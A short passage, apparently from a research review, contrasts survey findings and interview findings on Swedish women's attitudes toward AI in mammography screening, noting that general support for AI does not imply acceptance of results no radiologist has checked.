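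Findings on Swedish women's attitudes to AI can depend on how a study is done. *Developing a Typology of Women's Attitudes Towards AI Use* cites a Swedish study that found strong support even for fully autonomous AI, although women trusted a doctor working with AI most. But in *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, Viberg Johansson, Dembrower and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 women at the ScreenTrustCAD hospital, who generally saw AI as a complement to radiologists, not a replacement. Programmes considering rule-out should ask women whether they would accept a result no radiologist has checked, because general support for AI does not mean that they would.
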